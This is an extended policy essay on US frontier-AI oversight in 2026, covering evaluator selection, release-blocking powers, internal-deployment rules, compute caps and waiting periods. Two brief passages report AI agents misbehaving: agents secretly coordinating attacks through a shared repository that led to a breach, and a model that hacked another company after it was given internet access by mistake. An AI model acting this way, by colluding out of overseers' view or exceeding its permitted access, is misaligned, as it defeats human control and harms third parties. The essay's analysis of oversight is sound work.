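President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Bullock, in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the order a remarkable change of direction, because the administration had spent months dismissing AI's security risks and trying to override state safety laws.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

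According to the lobbying firm BGR Group, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for capability tests and a serious attempt to break the safeguards. The order lets the government decide only whether the model is covered, so the 30 days aren't a deadline for a decision.

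The order also states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model can't sue under it. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing didn't protect Anthropic. Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with export controls, a separate power that the order left untouched.

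On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Her sources described some of the contents:

- It covers closed-weight models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly.
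- Developers should submit a version close to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

The limit on employees is unusual because most rules don't cover internal deployment. But a company that submits a nearly finished model may already have used it internally for weeks.

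Smaller developers and those that publish weights complained that a few large companies had been told the rules and they had not. Some don't know whether they could submit a model. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Excluding open-weight models also excludes the Chinese models closest to the American frontier, although a voluntary American review probably wouldn't have covered those anyway.

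ARI objected on behalf of the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Five Democratic senators asked how the government was judging models in a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office released on the day of the meeting (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

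There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer could train its model to do well or badly on published hacking tasks, and criminals might use the results to choose a model. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the names of the responsible offices or the way to contest a finding. A company needs that information to comply, and it would be of almost no use to an attacker.

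### Private evaluators, and who picks them

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give private organisations a large role in overseeing AI developers. King supports the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because it would not fix technical standards in law. The government would instead license independent verification organisations to assess whether each very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed.

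The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a system in which private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISI, the government's testing centre, at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The piece argues for private verifiers over a larger CAISI because good tests don't exist yet, and competing organisations might invent them faster.

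That may be right, but developers would have a reason to look for a lenient verifier. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can quietly try all five has a 67 percent chance of finding one that passes the model (1 − 0.8^5). If a regulator picks one evaluator at random, the chance falls to 20 percent.

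Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a detailed plan for a federal law, would eventually use two evaluators for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. If the two disagreed markedly, further scrutiny would follow. In the example, an unsafe model would escape that scrutiny only if both evaluators missed the problem. The chance of that is about 13 percent, even after the developer has shopped around for its own evaluator. Evaluators who use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

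How evaluators are paid matters as much as how they are selected. ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the evaluators. It would also rotate evaluators and cap the share of income that each may earn from one developer. But a cap of 25 percent, for example, would require every evaluator to have at least four paying clients. Only about five American companies had agreements for CAISI to test their frontier models by mid-2026, so each evaluator would have to work for nearly all of them, leaving little room for random assignment or rotation.

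For this reason, ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private ones only once enough of them are qualified. The government would still do some examinations itself, which would let it check the private results. Anthropic also thinks a mature group of evaluators doesn't exist yet, but would still require each developer to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

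Evaluators can also cause harm. In 2026 the testing company Irregular made a setup mistake that gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a hacking evaluation, and the model broke into another company's systems. Nolan's newsletter describes this as the third such disclosure by a major developer. A licence for evaluators should therefore cover their containment and security as well as their independence.

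### Three proposals for the government's power

OpenAI published its plan on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic followed eight days later, and ARI published its own in August. All three plans would require outside checks on frontier models, but the plans differ on what should happen when a check goes badly.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, on listed grounds | No | Yes |
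| Who assesses the risk? | The developer and an outside evaluator | CAISI, the developer and outside assessors | Government examiners, later helped by private ones |
| What if the government or a court is slow? | A temporary order could expire | The developer may release the model | An emergency order expires |
| What happens to state laws on the same risks? | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals | Federal law replaces them | Stricter ones stay |

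In **Anthropic's** plan, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards working.

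The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power, which lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself. The law might bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court procedure.

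The bar on the agency relying on its own judgment would have mattered a great deal in June. Amazon's researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the Commerce Department would have had to wait until Anthropic or an appointed evaluator agreed that the risk was significant. The evidence that later emerged suggests that this would have avoided an unnecessary shutdown. But if the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, they would still have had to wait for an assessment from Anthropic or from an evaluator that Anthropic might have chosen.

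In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with Anthropic's plan, Amodei compares the plan to the FAA's regulation of aircraft. The comparison fits the FAA's power to ground an aircraft better than its power to certify one. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, but under the plan a developer with no violations could release a new model without waiting for the agency's consent.

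OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a fixed check before public release but no veto. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards. The developer would then decide what to do, and would have to disclose CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

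This would be faster than licensing, and publicity puts some pressure on a company. A developer that released a model against CAISI's written advice would be in a weak position in court if the model caused a disaster. But the pressure is weakest when a competitor is about to release something similar, which is when a developer is most tempted to ignore advice. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with leaving every release to the company.

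*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the plan, notes that most of what the system needs to work has not been built, and that much of the work falls to policymakers. This makes the deadline riskier than it looks, because Congress could turn the evaluation into a formality by underfunding CAISI, without repealing anything.

**ARI** lists conditions that any federal law should meet, whether or not it follows ARI's own plan. Government must have the final say on standards, which must be binding. Models must pass serious tests before release and undergo further testing afterwards. The law must define a procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model and require independent checks that developers meet the standards. It should override state laws only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions. OpenAI's proposal does not meet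 these conditions because it has no way to prohibit a release. Anthropic's comes closer, but the developer would still write the framework it must follow, and the agency might not be allowed to judge for itself whether the framework was good enough.

In ARI's plan, the government makes that judgment and never delegates it. Developers would also have to state in their frameworks the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model. If the regulator and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would halt until they settled it. This strong default would give an examiner considerable leverage over a company that loses money every day. The default needs a deadline at least as much as CAISI's evaluation does.

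### Blocking internal use

In June, Amodei wrote about blocking or reversing a model's release. In November, he proposed that the government should also be able to block a developer from training a frontier model or using it internally. ARI's August plan had already covered internal deployment in both its ordinary standards and its emergency powers. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

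Such a power is hard to use because regulators can see a release but usually can't see internal use. OpenAI's researchers later traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into something like a message board, where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a legislative response on 23 July, about eleven weeks after the first notes. Even an agency with full power to stop internal use would have had no reason to do so in May, because it wouldn't have known about the notes.

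An agency therefore needs early information if it is to block internal use. The law could require developers to notify the agency before staff start using a model above a set capability, give examiners access to the logs, and protect employees who report problems. It should also allow narrow orders, because an agency that can only shut down all work on a model may hesitate to act, and a complete halt could stop the safety research needed to fix the problem. Cutting the model off from outside networks, or limiting it to supervised use by a small team, would often be enough.

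### Capture, punishment and informal pressure

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that giving a government body power over releases would invite three problems. The companies it regulates could come to steer its decisions (regulatory capture), politicians could use it to punish companies they dislike, and developers would be unsure of their legal position. Cato thinks the danger of punishment is greater for AI than for most products because models produce speech, which governments have always been tempted to control.

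Cato's second argument is that the informal system of 2026 was worse than formal licensing. Congress defines the powers of an agency like the FDA, which must decide on technical grounds linked to particular risks, give reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead received verbal evidence, faced a legal tool that nobody in the industry had expected, and had to negotiate privately to get its model back. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but wants Congress to create a system with clear limits, because the alternative is "a licensing system in disguise".

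Cato's worry about capture has some support on the other side of the debate. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency, and Why the FDA* acknowledges that approval could turn into box-ticking and create opportunities for capture. The evidence that the government punished Anthropic is weaker. Cato infers from the Fable 5 episode that companies refusing "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had worked with the government on testing and was shut down anyway. Politico's report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model fits Cato's account better, but it is also consistent with the government sincerely believing the model was dangerous and acting after its requests failed.

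The proposals contain five defences against these abuses, and the Fable 5 order is a good test of them.

A list of grounds for refusing or withdrawing permission would have forced the Commerce Department to identify a violation. It is harder for an official to act on a dislike of a company's politics if the law requires them to point to a missing report or an evaluator's finding. But a phrase such as "significant risk" leaves a lot open to interpretation, and no list can anticipate every danger. ARI would add an emergency power that only named senior officials could use, for dangers that the standards missed.

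**Deadlines** stop a regulator from refusing by never answering, as NHTSA in effect did with GM's cars. They don't prevent hasty decisions, which were Anthropic's complaint. What happens when the regulator misses a deadline matters more than how long the deadline is. If a hosted model has passed its earlier stages, release by default is tolerable because the developer can still switch the model off. For published weights, a missed deadline should count as a refusal.

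**Published reasons** let competitors and reporters compare decisions and spot favouritism. In June, Anthropic had to test eight other models itself to show that they could produce the same attack. A regulator could publish the grounds for its decision, the test it used and the result, while showing the attack method only to the developer and a judge.

Assigning evaluators to companies at random makes it harder for a company to capture its evaluator. It doesn't help if the company has captured the agency that rates and licenses the evaluators. It also would have made no difference in June, when the government acted without an evaluator.

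**Court review** is the best protection against political punishment, because the judge doesn't work for the president. It has to be fast to be useful. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order takes effect at once but expires after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The June order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, so the government would have had until the same time on Monday to file its case. The order could then have stayed in force while the court considered it, but only for a fixed period. To win, the government would have needed substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and the evidence Anthropic described seems unlikely to have kept it off that long. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and might have accepted a weaker case than the law required.

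All five defences bind only the new power, so an official who finds it too slow could go back to export controls, as happened ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. A statute should make its own procedure the only way to stop a domestic release over the risks it covers, or apply the same deadlines and court review to export orders used for that purpose.

None of the five does much to prevent large companies from shaping the rules themselves. The August meeting shows how that can happen without corruption, just because the leading companies attended and smaller ones didn't. Publishing draft standards for comment would give smaller developers and outside researchers a chance to influence them. ARI would also end the system after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so that a captured agency could not continue by default.

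### The law in December 2026

In early December 2026, no federal law required a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The June framework and the White House accord that companies signed in September were both voluntary. The government could still use export controls to stop a model, with all the problems they caused in June.

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) are the three states that have passed frontier AI laws. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, describes them as transparency laws. They require large developers to publish how they assess and manage serious risks, and to report serious incidents. ARI points out that none of them guarantees that the published safety practices are adequate. So a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The laws are still useful to a future regulator because they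 create a record of each company's promises and give the company a reason to keep them.

Their future is uncertain. The June order built on one from December 2025 about overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. In Congress, how much state law to override has been part of nearly every negotiation:

- An early June draft from Obernolte and Trahan combined voluntary federal reviews with a three-year override of state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It also included audits by licensed evaluators and a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the level above which California's law adds its extra duties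 for large developers, that is 0.2 percent of a year's sales.
- The FRONTIER Act, their later bill, narrowed the override to three specific functions and added an emergency power, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.
- A Senate draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September.

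*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

That same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would mandate safety reviews. A single objection can stop a bill under that procedure, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode doesn't show whether a majority would have supported it. Warner promised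 to keep pushing, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November.

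## Pacing the use of AI to build better AI

Restricting a model's public release still leaves its developer free to use it inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced AI systems to be used internally first, where one of their main uses is helping to build the next model.

### The loop inside the company

The loop has four steps:

1. The developer finishes training a model, A.
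2. Its researchers run many copies of A, which write code, test new training methods and prepare data.
3. The developer uses the results to train a better model, B.
4. B takes over from A and helps to finish the next round sooner.

A developer can use model A to help build model B, and B to help build a third, without releasing any of them to the public. Suppose each round takes four months, and a regulator tests every model for six months before public release. When A is released, the developer will have been working with B for two months and will be halfway to the third model. If AI help cuts each round to two months, the developer will have finished three newer models by then. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

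Existing rules mostly don't address the use of AI to build better AI. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the US and EU rules of 2025 often left it unclear whether they covered internally deployed systems.

The best evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

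The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At the low end, AI is hardly speeding up its own development yet. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

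Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

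People who want to slow the use of AI to build better AI often don't say how. Leicht (2026) worries in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a better one first. Three mechanisms are concrete enough to compare.

### A waiting period

Under a waiting period, a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones until a fixed time has passed. Its researchers meanwhile keep using the previous model. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. In August, AI Futures Project suggested nine months.

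An auditor has to establish when the developer finished the model and how the developer has used it since. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a way to check the date. The developer sends the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and the delay is counted from that day. Changing any weight changes the fingerprint, so the developer can't substitute a newer model undetected. To check how the model has been used, the auditor needs computing logs that show which model the researchers are running.

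A developer could try to get around the wait in several ways:

- **Taking small steps.** A series of small updates might never count as a significant advance. Annawang would therefore compare every version with the last model that completed its wait.
- **Relabelling the work.** Staff could record capability research as safety testing, which the rule allows during the wait. Auditors would have to read a sample of the sessions.
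- **Borrowing a model.** While its own model waits, a developer could do its research with one that a rival put on sale last week. The rule should cover every new frontier model, whoever made it.

Annawang would let the developer keep training a model during the wait. If the wait also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused improvements would pile up until training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that is already causing damage.

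### A cap on computing for research

The second rule limits how much of its computing power a developer may use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could measure this. It would log every job on its chips, convert usage on different kinds of chip to a common unit, and classify each job by purpose. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

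Their example shows how a company's computing might change under such a cap.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data reused for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would have far more capacity to serve customers, which makes a cap easier to bear than a halt. However, those customers would use older models than they otherwise would.

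The easiest way to cheat is to misclassify research. An experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and a company under pressure will call it safety research. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, and would require each disclosure to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company put outside that category. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company pausing by itself can define the pause around its existing teams. A law would instead need a definition that fits every company.

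A company could also run experiments on computers that the auditor doesn't know about. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of all computing, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than it reported.

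A percentage cap also weakens as the company's total computing grows. Cutting research's share from 66 to 20 percent initially removes about 70 percent of its computing, but once the total has grown 3.3-fold, researchers have as much as before the cut. A cap on the absolute amount of research computing avoids this.

Researchers disagree about how much less computing would slow AI down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI research accelerates itself without more chips, so it can't be used to predict what a cap on computing would do if this feedback were strong. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 training innovations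 used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubts that compute caps alone would slow AI enough. But his evidence concerns the computing that each innovation needed, and a cap on a company's total computing would also limit how many failed ideas it could try.

Slowing capability research also faces an economic objection. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that needs more computing for safety research and can take it from customers or from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, taking computing from customers, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent in the model. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. If that is right, safety research matters more than slower capability research. However, the result depends on how quickly extra computing produces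 useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

### A safety case before training or use

The third rule requires a developer to convince outside evaluators that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the evaluators reject the argument, the developer has to stop until it has answered their objections. This review can take place before training, before internal use, or both. Amodei supports a version in which models above certain capability thresholds can't go ahead unless safety and security have improved to match.

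The rule is attractive because it responds to danger. A company that finds a better way to control its models may proceed sooner, whereas a cap or a fixed wait slows careful and careless companies equally. The evaluators would need to work inside the company, with roughly the access that employees have, and somebody would need the legal power to block internal use.

A developer can get around this rule without hiding anything by writing a persuasive case for a risky model. It can choose tests the model is likely to pass, and before training there is no model to test.

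### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic has tried weak versions of two of these rules on itself. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January because its security and alignment did not meet the standard it wanted for the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. This resembles a safety-case gate, except that Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether its work meets it.

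The company is also trying a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that even a short wait prevents the tightest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. The wait also gives researchers time to study the model first.

Anthropic's training delay did not stop its other research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes. But according to Rojas, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference (running models efficiently) to projects such as alignment.

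A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Outsiders can't tell, but a verified record of how the company used its computers before and during the delay would help a great deal.

### How much time the delays would buy

Lifland used AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a waiting period starting in January 2027. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians.

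| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

By comparison, Lifland estimates only two to three days for the six-week training delay. A 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, keeping the company's researchers two weeks behind their own frontier for as long as the rule lasts. The training delay happens only once.

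A rough calculation shows how the wait builds up. Suppose AI's contribution to the speed of research doubles every six months. Researchers who have to use models 60 days old then work at 2^(−60/182), or about 80 percent, of the speed they could have had. With a 14-day wait they work at about 95 percent. A year's progress would take roughly three months longer under the first rule and three weeks longer under the second. (The effect is smaller while people still do much of the work, since the wait doesn't slow them.)

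If AI's contribution doubled every 60 days instead, a 60-day wait would halve the speed of research. The same wait therefore slows the loop more as the loop gets faster, which fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. This effect also helps explain why the estimated delays are longer for later milestones.

The training delay has so little effect because pretraining is only one part of the research. Staff can keep testing ideas with the models they have, then apply what they learn when the run starts. Lifland's estimate covers only the postponed run, so moving 100 people off capability work might matter more than the postponement.

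All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland describes his as medians of wide distributions, and Gould and Bostock's results come from the same group's model, so they are not independent support. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so it could achieve less. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

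The ranking of the estimates is more reliable than their sizes, because restricting the loop repeatedly should have more effect than delaying one part of it once. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposed waits would fall well short of the extra "year or two" that he said could greatly reduce the risk.

A strict compute cap might get closer. In a post with the same title as their detailed proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress driven by AI research, by about a year. They work for AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. They say they aren't confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

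### Capping compute or judging danger

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes two main arguments against relying on safety cases.

The first is that a gate on dangerous models may act too late and miss other dangers. He compares it to a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may take longer to work than expected. A company that never builds a dangerous model can also discover a training method that a foreign government then steals.

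The second is that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so evaluators would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects dangerous models to get through anyway, with a stamp of approval for their developers. He adds that developers would have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, such as hacking exercises, and everyone would then know less about what AI can do.

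The first argument works against a narrow safety case but less well against a broad one. Amodei wants risk assessments to cover security as well as alignment and monitoring, so weak protection against theft could be a reason to stop. A regulator can also require approval well before models reach the capabilities it fears. The second argument is harder to answer, because a safety case for a very capable model would have to rely on behaviour tests, the least reliable evidence available.

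Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use to moving computing away from capability research, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. In a reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but they think the difference is small enough that supporters should push for whichever is more feasible. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting, structural benefits.

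Caps and waits still require disputed judgments, because someone must decide which experiments count as capability research. But an auditor makes hundreds of these decisions, so a few mistakes change the total only slightly, whereas one wrong decision about a safety case can get a dangerous model approved. A law could therefore set the normal pace with a cap and a wait, and use safety cases for exceptions. A developer with a convincing case might get a shorter wait, while one whose model had misbehaved would wait longer. If the evaluators couldn't agree, the researchers would keep using the older model.

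Westover objects to waiting until the science is mature before slowing down, not to risk assessment itself. He accepts that safety cases could also hold American companies back for too long and let an adversary get ahead. Lifland would go further than any of these rules and pause AI research before seeking a deal with China.

### Proposed bans on self-improving AI

A ban on self-improving AI would need a definition of self-improvement, though it sounds simpler than any of these rules. Amodei describes a range. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other, a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and that successor builds the next. He calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should do it.

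Banning only that extreme would achieve little, because a company could have one employee approve each step. Banning all use of AI in AI research would stop work that companies have done safely for years. Amodei offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

Westover suggests stricter limits that are still easy to state. A law could ban the use of models made after January 2026 for AI research, or ban all computing for such research. The first option is a freeze, which would keep researchers on the same models until the law changed, whereas a waiting period would give them better models as time passed.

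Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, instead propose limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, with the limit changing as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Reece observes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far it gets ahead of people. A limit on intelligence would be much harder to enforce than a date or a share of computing, because examiners would need a way to measure the intelligence of systems smarter than themselves.

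A California bill would turn two of the three rules into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill combines a cap on the share of computing used for frontier research with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

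SB 27 would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay. During the wait, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

The waiting period runs from the developer's last change to the model's weights, so every update starts a new one. A company that retrained its AI research assistant each week could never use the latest version for frontier research, and would have to set aside an unchanged copy until its waiting period ended.

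## Keeping the rule when competitors at home could break it

A waiting period hurts a company more when its rivals ignore it. SB 27 would bind every large developer it covers at once, but it is only a bill. Most of the restraint US developers showed in 2026 was their own choice or a response to a government request. A simple game shows why that kind of restraint is fragile, and how large a penalty must be for a company to do better by keeping the rule than by breaking it.

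### A game with two firms

Two developers, firm A and firm B, have each finished a new model, and a rule requires each to hold its model for three months. Each can hold or release early. Each cell of the table lists firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

| | B holds | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by holding. If B releases early, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding. Early release therefore gives A one unit more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release early and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

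Now suppose a firm that releases early pays a penalty P. Its payoffs fall to 4 − P if the rival holds and 2 − P if the rival doesn't. If P is above 1, holding is better in both cases, so A no longer has to guess what B will do.

If auditors detect a breach with probability q, the expected penalty is q × P, so P must exceed 1/q. If they catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be above 2. If they catch a quarter, it must be above 4, which is the firm's entire payoff from releasing alone. If auditors also wrongly accuse a compliant firm with probability f, the condition becomes P > 1/(q − f). For example, if they catch 50 percent of breaches and wrongly accuse 10 percent of compliant firms, the penalty must be above 2.5.

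If releasing a model a month early brings in $200 million in extra profit and auditors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than $400 million to deter early release. The draft bill that two House members circulated in June set the fine at $1 million per violation. Suspending the model would work better than a fixed fine, because the company's loss would grow with the sales it was trying to gain.

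The game leaves out later releases. Developers release several models a year, so a firm that breaks the rule now may face retaliation next time. Suppose each firm keeps the rule as long as the other has, and releases early in every round after the first breach. A firm that breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 when δ is above one half. Patient firms could then keep the rule without any fine. But firms can retaliate only if they see the breach, and a general release is much easier to see than internal use. A firm that expects the next model to decide the race also has little reason to care about later rounds.

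In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, is not in the racer's own interest. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

Their objection can change the game. Suppose early release by either firm brings both an expected loss of 1.5, and a second early release adds nothing to it. If both firms hold, each gets 3. If one releases alone, it gets 2.5 and the other gets −0.5. If both release, each gets 0.5. Firm A now prefers to hold if B holds and to release if B releases. Each firm mainly needs to know what the other is doing, so good verification might be enough to keep both holding without a penalty.

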